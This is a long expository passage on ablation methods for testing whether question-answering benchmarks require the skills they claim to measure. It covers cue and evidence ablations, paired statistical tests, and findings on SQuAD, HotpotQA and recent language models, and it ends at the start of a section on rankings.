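Evidence on word overlap comes mainly from tests that hide a sentence in a long text. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NOLIMA*, wrote questions that share almost no words with the hidden sentence. For example, the hidden sentence is that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is which character cannot eat brandade, a fish dish. In texts of 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B scored 98.5 when the question repeated words from the sentence. Without the shared words, it scored 56.2 on questions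 that needed one inference and 25.9 on those that needed two, like the brandade question.

Some of this fall is due to the extra reasoning that the questions without shared words require, rather than to the missing overlap. Among questions with no shared words, needing the second inference lowers scores by 30 points. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a small model, Qwen3-4B. Between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, the model's accuracy fell from 30.6% to 4.0% on NoLiMa but only from 85.2% to 75.4% on an ordinary question-answering task, though these tasks also differ in more than overlap.

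Some newer models can usually find evidence that shares few words with the question, while others still often miss it. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, adapted NoLiMa so that models had to cite the lines that supported their answers, in texts of up to a million characters. In one version, a second hidden sentence supplied the background fact that links the question to the first hidden sentence. Gemini 3 Flash cited the first sentence in 99.5% of cases, GPT-5 in 95.1%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 64.6% and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B in 26.1%. The second sentence may have made the task easier than the original, so these figures don't measure progress since 2025.

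## How an ablation test works

Many of the experiments described so far remove something from a model's input and score the model again. Engineers already tested the parts of a model this way. They remove a layer, and if the score stays the same, they conclude that the model doesn't need it. Benjamin Heinzerling proposed doing the same to datasets in *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*, a 2019 essay in The Gradient about Niven and Kao's finding that BERT could often pick the right warrant without seeing the argument. The title refers to a horse that seemed to solve simple problems but was reacting to its handler's unintended signals.

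Heinzerling suggested four "dataset ablations":

- giving the model only part of the input
- shuffling the words or sentences
- replacing nouns and verbs with random ones
- giving some or all of the examples random labels

Randomizing the labels changes the answers but not the inputs. If a model scores nearly as well with random labels as with the real ones, it probably learned little about the task. Heinzerling also wanted new datasets to go through a "public beta", during which researchers would claim only that a model does well on the dataset, not that it can do the task. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020), a survey of problems with machine-learning datasets, adopted the term "ablation" for experiments that compare models trained on incomplete and complete inputs.

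### Removing the cue or removing the evidence

Cue ablation removes a suspected cue and keeps the evidence for the answer. Evidence ablation removes something the intended skill depends on and keeps the rest, as Heinzerling does by changing the input. In the lighthouse example, the question is when the harbour board replaced the lamp, and leftover annotation marks enclose the answer, 1902.

A cue ablation would delete the marks. The passage still gives the date, so a good reader should do as well as before, and a fall in score means the marks were helping. An evidence ablation would keep the marks and delete the question. A reader then doesn't know what to look for, so a good reader should nearly always fail, and a high score means the answer can be found without the question. A drop from 90 to 30 is therefore evidence of a flaw in the benchmark if the researcher removed the marks, but not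 if the researcher removed the question.

An evidence ablation can reveal that a shortcut exists before anyone knows what it is. A cue ablation can measure how much one cue contributes, but researchers must already suspect that cue. Whether an ablation removes evidence or a cue depends on the intended skill. Removing red from Zhao and colleagues' policy documents was an evidence ablation because the question was about what the writer had marked. It would have been a cue ablation if annotators had added the red to mark their answers.

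### The argument behind an evidence ablation

Sugawara, Inui, Stenetorp and Aizawa put the reasoning into symbols in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*. Let x be a question with its passage, y the gold answer, f a model, s a skill, and σ an operation that removes the features s needs. If

f(x) = y and f(σ(x)) = y,

then x is solvable without s.

One of their operations replaces each word with a code made up of its part of speech and a number, and a repeated word keeps the same code. In the Lourdes question, "Virgin Mary" becomes "noun7 noun8" in both the question and the passage, and "Saint Bernadette Soubirous" becomes "noun27 noun28 noun29". A BERT model trained on such codes still picked the right three codes as the answer. The codes don't reveal that the text is about an apparition, so the model must have matched patterns of codes.

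The inference rests on five premises:

1. The model answers the original question correctly.
2. The operation removes everything in the input that the skill needs.
3. The model also answers the altered question correctly, and not by luck.
4. The model cannot work out what the operation removed.
5. The operation adds nothing that points to the answer.

If a model answers the altered question correctly, the question can be answered without the skill, so a correct answer is not evidence of the skill. Requiring a correct answer to the original question as well screens out some lucky guesses, because a model that fails with the full text but succeeds with less of it probably guessed.

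It is often hard to remove all the information a skill depends on. To test reasoning about causes, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues deleted words such as "because" and "therefore". But a passage can convey a cause without such words, as in "Lightning struck the tower. The roof burned down." If a model still answers correctly after the deletion, the test shows only that the model can do without the explicit causal words.

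Luck is hard to rule out for a single question, so researchers compare the score on a whole dataset with what a system could get without reading. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, calculate the share of above-chance performance that survives:

R = 100 × (score after ablation − c) / (original score − c),

where c is the chance score. This matters for SQuAD 2.0, where always abstaining scores 50.1 on the public questions. If an ablation lowers a model from 82 to 66, the model seems to keep 80% of its score, but with c set to 50.1, R is only 50%.

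### Why one success is enough and one failure is not

A single model that answers a question without using the skill shows that the question does not require it. If the model fails after the ablation, another model might still succeed, so the failure does not show that the question requires the skill. For the same reason, an ablation is uninformative about questions that the model could not answer before the ablation. One model is therefore enough for the method, provided it is reasonably good.

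A model can also fail because the altered input is unlike its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* with an image classifier that was 76.68% accurate. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in the test images with an average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New models trained on images altered the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images still contained most of the information, but the original classifier had never learned to use it in that form.

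Removing words can also bias a language model toward one answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed all the nouns from MNLI, a dataset in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the items, up from 52%. Measured by raw accuracy, it kept only 22% of its above-chance performance. Subtracting each answer's average score before choosing the highest corrected for the bias and raised that figure to 49%. A span reader that can abstain might likewise do so more often when a passage looks damaged, even if it could still find the answer.

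An evidence ablation that finds no artefacts does not show that a dataset has none. Researchers often run the test as a partial-input baseline, in which they remove part of every example in the training and test sets, then train a new model from scratch on what remains. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built a dataset of sentence pairs that defeats this test. They put one code word in each sentence so that the two together identified the label but neither did alone. A model that sees only one sentence can do no better than chance, even though a model that sees both can score 100% from the code words alone.

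The same thing could happen in a span benchmark if every sentence were numbered and each question's identifier ended in the number of the sentence with the answer. Deleting the question and its identifier would make the sentence numbers useless, so a passage-only model would fail and the benchmark would look sound despite the cue.

Feng and colleagues also looked for a real example in the inference dataset SNLI. A BERT model that saw only the second sentence of each pair scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, so the extra word let the model solve 15% of the examples it had missed. In one case the word was "camera" and the second sentence said that a boy was crying. The model correctly chose "contradiction", and the most similar training examples described children smiling at cameras. Feng and colleagues call this an artefact because the noun seems useless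 to people. But a noun carries some meaning, so their invented dataset is a clearer example.

### What a success does not show

If a model still scores well after the evidence is removed, the benchmark doesn't fully test the intended skill, but the model may still have it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) similarly argues that a high score from a partial-input baseline proves that the dataset contains a cue, but a model that sees the whole input may not rely on it. According to *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), Srikanth and Rudinger asked whether models that see the whole input rely on such cues, and proposed using altered examples to find out.

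Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight language models on 148 new sentence pairs, written to avoid the best-known cues. With the full text, the models got 93–98% right. This is evidence that the models can draw the inference when those cues are missing, although much of MNLI can be solved without that skill.

A model may also do well because it learned the answers during training. In another test, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that supplies a passage of evidence with each question. With the evidence removed, five models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance. A simple classifier given only the wording of the questions did no better than always giving the more common answer, which suggests that the wording doesn't reveal the answers. The researchers think the models were using biomedical knowledge. If so, the questions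 are poor tests of reading, but the cause isn't a leftover mark or template that could be removed from the data. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues suggest using fictional passages, whose contents a model cannot have learned beforehand.

### When a model can restore what was deleted

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues call deleted material reconstructable if a reader can guess it from what is left. Whether material is reconstructable matters only if the answer depends on it.

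| | Answer does not depend on the deleted material | Answer depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Reader cannot guess it | A correct answer shows that the skill is unnecessary | The reader should fail |
| Reader can guess it | A correct answer shows that the skill is unnecessary | A correct answer is misleading |

Suppose a passage contains "The dog bit the postman", and the question is "Whom did the dog bite?" A researcher removes the word order by shuffling the sentence into "postman the bit dog the". A reader who knows that dogs bite postmen more often than the reverse restores the original sentence and answers correctly. This shows that the question is a poor test of whether someone can tell from word order who bit whom. The reader still relied on an idea of who bit whom, so the question may still require one.

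To see how often this happens, annotators checked 20 questions from SQuAD and 20 from a multiple-choice benchmark after four kinds of deletion. They could sometimes guess missing function words, but found no case where the answer depended on the guess. With only 20 questions from each benchmark, the check would miss the problem about 5% of the time even if it affected one in seven questions.

Some language models may also be better at guessing than the human annotators were. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) reports that GPT-4 handled text with scrambled letters within words almost perfectly, and its tests included questions about such passages. A shuffling ablation moves whole words or sentences instead, so this is only a hint that a model might restore their order too.

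Models may even reconstruct a missing question. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) describes a test for this with multiple-choice items. A model sees only the answer options, guesses the original question, and then answers its own guess. As a control, the model gets the same options with an unrelated question from the same test set, to check whether it ignores the question and chooses by the options alone. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports cases where models inferred the original question in their written reasoning. Extractive benchmarks have no answer options, which makes the question harder to guess, but a passage with a single striking fact might be enough to suggest it.

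Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2021), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, recommend checking whether people can answer the altered questions. If they can, the question probably does not require the skill. If only the model can, it is either using a pattern that people don't notice or reconstructing the original text where people can't. The score alone does not show which explanation is correct, and the two have different implications for the benchmark.

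### Testing a suspected mark

A cue ablation for a formatting mark takes six steps:

1. List the mark. Write down its exact form, any broken or variant forms, and where each occurs in the training and test sets.
2. Measure its coverage and productivity, meaning how many questions it applies to and how often it points to the answer.
3. Make a copy of the data without the mark, and correct the position of every gold span.
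4. Make a control copy that keeps the mark but loses an equal amount of neutral text.
5. Score the same model on the original and both copies, with the same prompt and scoring program, and save the result for each question.
6. Compare the two copies question by question and test whether the difference could be due to chance.

Coverage shows whether the rest is worth doing, since a rare mark can add very little to the score.

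Correcting the gold spans is easy to get wrong because many datasets store an answer's position as a character count. In the lighthouse passage, 124 characters come before "1902" in the clean version and 126 in the marked one, since `$!` adds two. If a program deletes the marks but keeps the old position, the four-character gold span becomes "02." and a space. The score would then fall even if the model had never used the marks. A simple check is to confirm that the text at each new position equals the recorded answer.

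Sugawara, Inui and colleagues avoided the problem in their evidence ablations by replacing each deleted word with an unknown-word token. Before shuffling a passage, they cut it into pieces as long as the gold span, so that the answer stayed in one piece. Such methods can leave traces of the edit, which may become new cues.

The control copy is needed because any deletion might disturb the model. For a pair of marks with four characters in total, the control could remove a four-letter word from a sentence irrelevant to the question. The word should be about as far from the answer as the marks are, if the passage allows it. Researchers who ablate models use the same kind of control. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), the control removes as many layers as the main test does. Hooker and colleagues found that removing the pixels that various methods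 had picked out as important often did no more damage than removing random pixels. Without the control, the fall in accuracy would have made those methods look successful.

### Testing paired differences

Suppose a model answers 240 of 300 marked questions correctly in the control copy and 226 in the copy without the marks, a drop of 4.7 percentage points. A test that treats the two results as separate samples gives a z of about 1.4, so the drop could easily be due to chance. A paired test also takes into account that both results come from the same 300 questions.

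For exact match, the usual choice is McNemar's test. Let b be the number of questions that the model gets right only with the marks, and c the number it gets right only without them. The statistic, as given in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

If b is 24 and c is 10, χ² is 13²/34 = 4.97, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The formula excludes the other 266 questions because the marks made no difference to them. It is unreliable when few answers change, so *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, switches to an exact version of the test when fewer than 25 change.

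McNemar's test needs right-or-wrong results, so it does not work for token F1. Dror and Reichart (2018) recommend a bootstrap or permutation test for F-scores. For a paired bootstrap, a program calculates the difference in F1 for each question, draws 300 of these differences at random with replacement, and averages them. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the difference is significant at about the 5% level.

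Both methods assume that the questions are independent, but in SQuAD and similar benchmarks several questions share a passage. A leftover mark in one passage can affect all of them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a standard error that allows for this:

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over passages of (Σ over the passage's questions of (dᵢ − d̄))² ),

where n is the number of questions, dᵢ is the difference for question i, and d̄ is the average difference.

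The correction can be large. Miller found that it raised the standard error of a single model's score on DROP from 0.44 to 1.34. In the invented case, the paired standard error is 1.9 points if the questions are independent. If the 300 questions came from 60 passages and the five questions on each passage always changed together, the standard error would be 4.3 points, and the fall of 4.7 points would no longer be significant. A bootstrap can also account for this dependence by resampling whole passages instead of individual questions.

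Testing many marks raises the risk of a false alarm. With ten harmless marks and independent tests at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks harmful is about 40%. A simple remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.5% here. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, makes the same point about ablation studies and leaderboards, and offers a single statistical model that handles pairing, shared passages and several comparisons.

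### Marks in the training data, the test data or both

A full ablation test of a fine-tuned reader requires training two readers, one with the marks and one without, and testing each on the test set with and without the marks. Removing the marks only from the test set covers half of this experiment. The table gives invented F1 scores.

| | Test set with marks | Test set without marks |
|---|---|---|
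| Trained with marks | 82 | 58 |
| Trained without marks | 74 | 73 |

The published score would be 82, because the benchmark has marks in both its training and test sets. If its makers had cleaned the data before release, the score would have been 73. The marks therefore inflate the score by an estimated 82 − 73 = 9 points.

Cleaning only the test set overstates the inflation. The score falls 24 points, from 82 to 58, but a reader trained on clean data can score 73 on the same clean test. Only 9 of the 24 points are therefore inflation. The other 15 come from the mismatch between training and test, because the first reader learned to look for marks and learned less about finding answers without them. The mismatch would also hurt that reader's performance on ordinary documents, but those 15 points aren't part of what the marks added to the benchmark score.

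The reader trained without marks scores 74 on test passages with marks and 73 when the marks are deleted, so they hardly help a reader that has not learned to use them. The small difference also suggests that deleting the marks did not damage the passages, since damage should have lowered this reader's score too.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used the same design for an evidence ablation, removing nouns from MNLI. RoBERTa scored 87.8% with nouns in both sets, 72.8% with nouns only in the training set, 85.8% with nouns only in the test set and 77.7% with no nouns in either. Removing nouns from the test set alone lowered the score by 15.0 points, but removing them from the training set as well recovered 4.9 of those points. In this ablation, the score with no nouns is the evidence against the benchmark, because it is far above the 33% expected from guessing among three labels.

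Retraining adds uncertainty that tests on individual questions do not capture. Niven and Kao trained BERT 20 times with different random seeds, and five runs scored close to chance because training had failed. The average was 67.1% with those runs and 71.6% without them. If one of the four scores came from a single failed run, that run could create or hide a large effect. For this reason, Hooker and colleagues trained five models for each version of their data.

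A prompted model is not fine-tuned on the benchmark, so the researcher can fill only the bottom row of the table. The researcher gives the model the same questions with and without the marks, and the difference, 74 − 73 in the invented case, estimates the inflation directly. However, if the model's pretraining data included a marked copy of the benchmark, the model may have learned what the marks mean, and companies rarely disclose enough for an outsider to check. The researcher can fill all four cells by fine-tuning an open-weight model, but the results then describe the fine-tuned versions.

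Worked examples in the prompt can roughly substitute for training. A researcher could put marks around the answer in the examples, the test question, both or neither. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran a similar test on two OLMo 3 models, using five examples either with or without nouns. Examples without nouns did not consistently help the models with noun-free questions. The share of performance the models kept differed by at most six points in either direction between the two kinds of example. Marks around the answer might give a different result, because they are a much simpler pattern to pick up from five examples than the absence of nouns.

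## What ablation has shown about QA benchmarks

Most published ablations of question-answering benchmarks remove evidence, such as the question or the word order, instead of a suspected cue.

### Removing the question or the passage

The crudest ablation withholds either the question or the passage. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) did this for five benchmarks. To test models on the passage alone, they kept each passage and its answer but attached a random question. To test models on the question alone, they replaced the passage with a meaningless one. An extractive model can only choose words that appear in the passage, so for SQuAD they built the replacement by scattering the answers to all of the original passage's questions among random words.

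The weakest benchmark was bAbI, a set of 20 tasks whose stories and questions a program writes from templates, using only 150 different words. Passage-only models scored above 50% on 14 of the tasks and above 80% on four. On task 3, the passage-only model got 60% right, while the same kind of model given both passages and questions got 39%. Extra information should not lower the score, so the second model probably failed to learn to use the questions, and we can learn little about the task from its 39%. On task 18, a question-only model got 91%, and a model given both got 93%.

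SQuAD held up much better. The table gives the scores of QANet, one of the strongest readers of the time.

| Input | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Question and passage | 70.7 | 79.1 |
| Passage only | 10.9 | 14.8 |
| Question only | 0.6 | 4.0 |

Kaushik and Lipton call SQuAD unusually well designed and point out that a model must consult the passage to select a span. But the passage-only score is a little less reassuring than it looks. Workers wrote up to five questions about each paragraph, and a model without the real question has no basis for answering them differently. If five questions have five different answers, the model can match at most one of them on average, or 20%. An exact match of 10.9 is more than half of that, so the passage alone reveals a good deal about which phrases the workers tended to ask about.

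The other three benchmarks ask a model to fill a gap in a sentence. In the Children's Book Test, the model reads 20 sentences from a book and supplies a missing word in the next one. When the word was a verb or a preposition, one model did slightly better without the 20 sentences than with them. On Who-did-What, where the missing word is a person's name, another model scored 67.0% with both passage and question and 52.2% with the passage alone. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that the model had memorised facts about particular people. On a similar benchmark built from CNN articles, which replaces names with codes, the same model's score fell from 77.8% to 38.3% when it was given only the passage.

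They urge dataset makers to routinely publish question-only and passage-only scores. They also suspect that researchers have a reason not to, because a paper introducing a dataset may be easier to publish without an unflattering ablation.

### Removing parts of both

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues removed smaller pieces in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*. They applied 12 operations to ten datasets and tested a large BERT model on the results. For three of the operations they also trained the model on altered text, to see how much of the damage came from unfamiliar input. They trained it on coded text from the start, since the codes mean nothing to a model that has not seen them. These are the main F1 scores for SQuAD 1.1:

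| What the model received | Trained on original text | Trained on altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 91.5 | – |
| Sentences in random order | 90.3 | – |
| Content words only | 80.7 | 85.4 |
| Only the sentence most similar to the question | 68.5 | – |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 62.1 | 82.4 |
| All words replaced by codes | – | 61.2 |
| All passage words shuffled | 35.9 | 68.0 |
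| No question | 12.0 | – |

Retraining on shuffled text recovered more than half of the loss from shuffling the whole passage, so much of the original drop came from the models' unfamiliarity with such text rather than from the missing word order. The retrained scores may be somewhat too high, however, because the shuffling never split a gold answer span, and a retrained model could learn to look for a run of words left intact.

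The score of 68.5 should be interpreted differently, because most SQuAD questions need only one sentence of the passage, and a good reader should also do well when given only that sentence. The score does show that a program can often find the right sentence by counting the words it shares with the question.

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues then compared the model with people on 20 SQuAD questions that it had answered perfectly when the text was unaltered. Annotators judged whether the altered text still gave a reasonable basis for the answer. It did for all 20 questions with content words only (the model scored 86.7), 14 with codes (77.6), 14 with words shuffled within sentences (70.5) and 8 with the whole passage shuffled (53.3). With so few questions, the gaps between people and the model are too small to mean much. But the results suggest that the model mostly used patterns that people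 can also see, rather than a hidden regularity of the dataset. The multiple-choice benchmark RACE looks worse. With its passages shuffled, people could solve 6 of 20 questions and the model solved 15, which suggests that the answer options contain cues.

SQuAD can do well in Kaushik and Lipton's test and badly in this one because the tests remove different things. A model cannot answer the Lourdes question without the passage, which contains the name, and is unlikely to find the answer without the question, because the passage has many other phrases to choose from. When both are present, a model can match the words they share, or the codes that stand for those words. A test that deletes either the question or the passage cannot detect that shortcut. The studies agree where they overlap, with BERT scoring 12.0 and QANet 14.8 when the question was removed.

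SQuAD remains a fair test of looking up facts, since matching words is a sensible way to do that. But the ablations count against the stronger claim that a high score requires grammar or an understanding of how sentences fit together. The problem extends beyond SQuAD. Across the ten datasets, BERT kept on average 89.2% of its score when given only the content words and 95.4% when the sentences were in random order.

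### Random labels and missing questions

Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, tested a smaller BERT model on SQuAD 2.0, TriviaQA, Natural Questions, QuAC and NewsQA. Their results show that an ablation can easily mislead researchers who ignore what a trivial strategy would score.

In one experiment, Sen and Saffari replaced the answers to 90% of the answerable training questions with random strings from the same passage. On answerable test questions, the BERT model trained on SQuAD still scored 32.1 F1, down from 78.5, while the one trained on TriviaQA fell from 46.8 to zero. They conclude that some SQuAD questions must be trivial. But SQuAD has about 87,000 answerable training questions, so roughly 8,700 correct answers remained. BERT may have learned from those, since the random strings had no consistent pattern.

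In another experiment, they deleted the questions from the test data. The SQuAD model scored 49.5, about 65% of its original 75.6 and no better than the 50.1 it would get by always abstaining. The other four datasets also contain unanswerable questions, so abstaining may account for part of the scores without questions there too.

The result on Natural Questions is more convincing. The model scored 50.3 when given only the first word of each question, compared with 73.5 when given the full question. A simple program that chose the first person mentioned for "who", the first date for "when" and so on scored 35.9. A model can therefore get much of its score on this dataset by matching the expected answer type.

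Sen and Saffari negated every test question, for example by changing "was" to "wasn't", and checked how often the models still gave the original answer. The SQuAD model almost never did, scoring 2.0 F1 against the original answers, while the other models kept 48–94% of their original scores. In the SQuAD model's training data, 85% of questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" are unanswerable, so the model could have learned to abstain whenever it saw either word, without understanding negation.

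### Single-paragraph shortcuts in HotpotQA

HotpotQA questions are supposed to require two paragraphs, so a model that can't combine paragraphs should fail to answer them. This claim is more specific than the one made for SQuAD, which makes it easier to test.

In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a reader that runs BERT on each of the ten paragraphs separately and returns the answer from the paragraph it scores as most likely to contain one. It scored 67.1 F1 on the development set, while the best published system at the time scored 69.8 on the test set.

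In one of their examples, the question is what the former name is of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. The reader is meant to learn from the paragraph about the reserve that the animal is the bonobo, then find the former name, "pygmy chimpanzee", in the paragraph about bonobos. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can find the answer without the paragraph about the reserve.

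People can also often answer these questions without both paragraphs. On 200 questions in which one paragraph leads to the other, graduate students scored 87.4 F1 with all ten paragraphs, and another group scored 82.1 without the first paragraph of the chain. Min and colleagues sorted 100 such questions by hand and found that 27 needed both paragraphs. Another 35 were solvable because the irrelevant paragraphs offered no other answer of the right type, 26 contained more information than was needed to answer them, and 8 were ordinary one-paragraph questions. The remaining 4 had faulty answers. Questions that compare two things, such as which of two writers was born first, were harder to answer from one paragraph. On those that clearly needed both, the single-paragraph reader scored close to chance.

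Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model that scored each sentence on its own. The model picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random choice, and for 88.0% of SQuAD questions. These figures overstate what such a model could score on the real task, because a sentence may contain several plausible answers and the model did not have to choose between them.

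They also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test by pairing each correct answer with nine other names from the paragraphs. A model that saw only the question and the options got 68.0% right, while a model that also read the paragraphs got only slightly more, 70.0%. The span format is less vulnerable to this shortcut because it doesn't give the model a short list of candidates.

When Sugawara, Inui and colleagues kept only the sentence most similar to the question, BERT's score on HotpotQA fell from 63.6 to 16.9, so plain word matching is not the benchmark's weakness. The presence of irrelevant paragraphs matters more. When the researchers replaced all words with codes, BERT scored 16.8 on the full set of ten paragraphs but 56.4 without the irrelevant ones.

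One remedy is to choose irrelevant paragraphs that are harder to rule out. Min and colleagues took 50 candidates for each question and kept the eight from which their single-paragraph reader was most likely to draw an answer. The reader's score fell from 67.1 to 46.8. Retraining it on paragraphs chosen the same way raised the score to 60.1, so most of the apparent improvement in the benchmark came from using paragraphs that the original trained model had not learned to handle.

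These experiments show that a model can do well without combining paragraphs, but they don't show how much other models rely on that. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, devised a test that works on any reader. Suppose the question is which country became independent in the year the Cold War began. One paragraph gives the year and the other says that India became independent in 1947. The test has three steps:

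1. Run the reader without the first paragraph.
2. Run it again without the second.
3. Keep whichever answer the reader was more confident in.

If that answer is right, the reader can find it without connecting the two facts, perhaps because India is the only country in the text with a date of independence. Trivedi and colleagues call this disconnected reasoning. For each question, they take the lower of the reader's normal score and its score on this test, so that a lucky success on the altered input doesn't count if the reader fails on the original. The average of these lower scores is the part of the benchmark score that disconnected reasoning can explain. They credit the rest to combining facts.

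XLNet scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 of those points remained as evidence that it combined facts. A much simpler reader, based on the one in the original HotpotQA paper, had roughly as many such points. When the readers also had to name the two supporting paragraphs, XLNet led by 14 points, but only 3 of those came from combining facts. As a check, the test was also run on a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time, and almost the whole score was attributed to disconnected reasoning, as it should be.

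The figure of 17.5 probably underestimates what XLNet did, because a model that can answer with a paragraph missing may still use that paragraph when it is there. Trivedi and colleagues also warn that the test penalises a model for already knowing the missing fact. A current language model would not need a paragraph to know when the Cold War began, for example, so the test is less suitable for today's models than it was for XLNet.

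They also used the idea to make the dataset harder. Each question now has one complete version and two versions that lack a supporting paragraph, and a model gets credit only if it identifies the complete one. They removed an irrelevant paragraph from the complete version so that models can't identify it by its length. An XLNet model trained to score as well as possible without connecting facts scored 59.8 on the original questions and 40.7 on the new ones.

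### Ablations of current language models

For a prompted model, removing the passage mostly tests what the model already knows. *No Mean Feat*, a study of ways to compress long inputs, includes SQuAD scores for four sizes of the Qwen3 model. *No Mean Feat* (2025) reports the following F1 scores:

| Parameters | With passage | Without passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 81.6 | 7.9 |
| 1.7 billion | 83.7 | 12.7 |
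| 4 billion | 85.8 | 17.7 |
| 8 billion | 86.5 | 20.3 |

The score without the passage rises by 12 points from the smallest model to the largest, while the score with the passage rises by only 5. The most likely explanation is that larger models generally store more facts about the world. If the trend continues, the strongest models could answer a considerable share of SQuAD from memory, although the results from these four models aren't enough to estimate that share.

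Such figures depend heavily on the instructions. Wu and colleagues asked four OLMo models the same kind of question without the passage and allowed "unanswerable" as a reply. The models answered only 2–6% of questions correctly on SQuAD 1.1 and 3–9% on HotpotQA. On SQuAD 2.0 they answered 52–56% correctly, presumably because so many of its questions are unanswerable even with the passage.

Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, obtained even lower scores. They tested five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on questions that require two documents, using the Wikipedia-based MuSiQue and NeoQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about invented news events. Without any documents, no model scored above 2% on MuSiQue, and most of the models chose "Unanswerable" every time on NeoQA. The researchers take this as confirmation that the models rely on the documents and not on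 memory. That conclusion is too strong for MuSiQue, because a model may decline to answer even when it has memorized the answer. The models could hardly have memorized the answers to NeoQA, since its events are fictional.

They also ran the reverse test, giving the models only the two relevant documents. Llama 3.1 8B answered 40.5% of the MuSiQue questions exactly, compared with an average of 23.3% when 16 irrelevant documents were included, so finding the evidence was a large part of the difficulty. The paper is inconsistent about whether irrelevant documents also reduce Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MuSiQue when it reasons at length first. Neither condition shows whether the questions need both documents. Testing that would have required removing one of the two, as Min and Trivedi did for HotpotQA.

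The same study directly measured how much a pointer to the answer helps, which few studies have done. In some runs, the prompt stated which two documents held the answer. On MuSiQue, this raised accuracy by 1.7 to 12.2 points, depending on the model and the documents' positions, and all 36 comparisons were statistically significant. On NeoQA, the gains ranged from 0.5 to 6.4 points. A benchmark that accidentally revealed these document numbers in every prompt could inflate such models' scores by similar amounts.

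Several benchmark papers now include tests for prior knowledge. *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, reports that average accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.31 when the document was removed. The paper concludes that performance comes largely from the text. That is true on average, but 0.31 is high for models that can't see the document, and they could still answer questions about well-known facts, such as the 2030 target date for a malaria goal.

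*RECON* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, uses the ablation as a filter. Three models tried all 1,604 questions without the source files, and *RECON* removed the 190 that at least two of them got right. The models were asked to abstain when unsure, so the filter probably missed some questions they could have guessed.

It is also unusually easy for a model to notice when all the evidence has been removed. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) tested models on puzzles about unfamiliar languages after deleting one translated example that a question depended on. The models rarely abstained, and they often still gave the correct answer. These are not span questions, but the contrast with the MuSiQue results suggests that a model's refusal to answer without any evidence is a poor guide to how it handles incomplete evidence.

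Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, combines the no-evidence and gold-only conditions in one measure. The share of the available benefit that a model gets from its context is

(S − S₀) / (S₁ − S₀),

where S is its score with the context, S₀ its score with no evidence and S₁ its score with only the annotated evidence. Suppose two models both score 0.60 with the context and 0.80 with the annotated evidence. If the first scores 0.10 with no evidence, it has gained 0.50 of a possible 0.70, or 71%. If the second scores 0.50 with no evidence, it has gained only 33%.

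The measure fails when the annotated evidence doesn't help, and it can exceed 100% because annotators may leave out a neighbouring sentence that makes the answer clearer. It also doesn't distinguish reliance on an artefact from genuine reading, so a model that followed a leftover bracket in the full context would appear to use the evidence very well.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran the closest recent match to the finer deletions that Sugawara and colleagues tried. They used QNLI, a task built from SQuAD in which a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. With nouns removed, the larger of two OLMo 3 models kept 44% of its above-chance performance and the smaller one kept 56%. Current models can evidently still match many questions to sentences when much of the content is missing, although choosing between yes and no is easier than selecting a span.

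### Do inflated scores change the rankings?

One reply to these findings is that researchers mainly use benchmarks to compare methods. If an artefact adds ten points to every model's score, the better method still scores higher.

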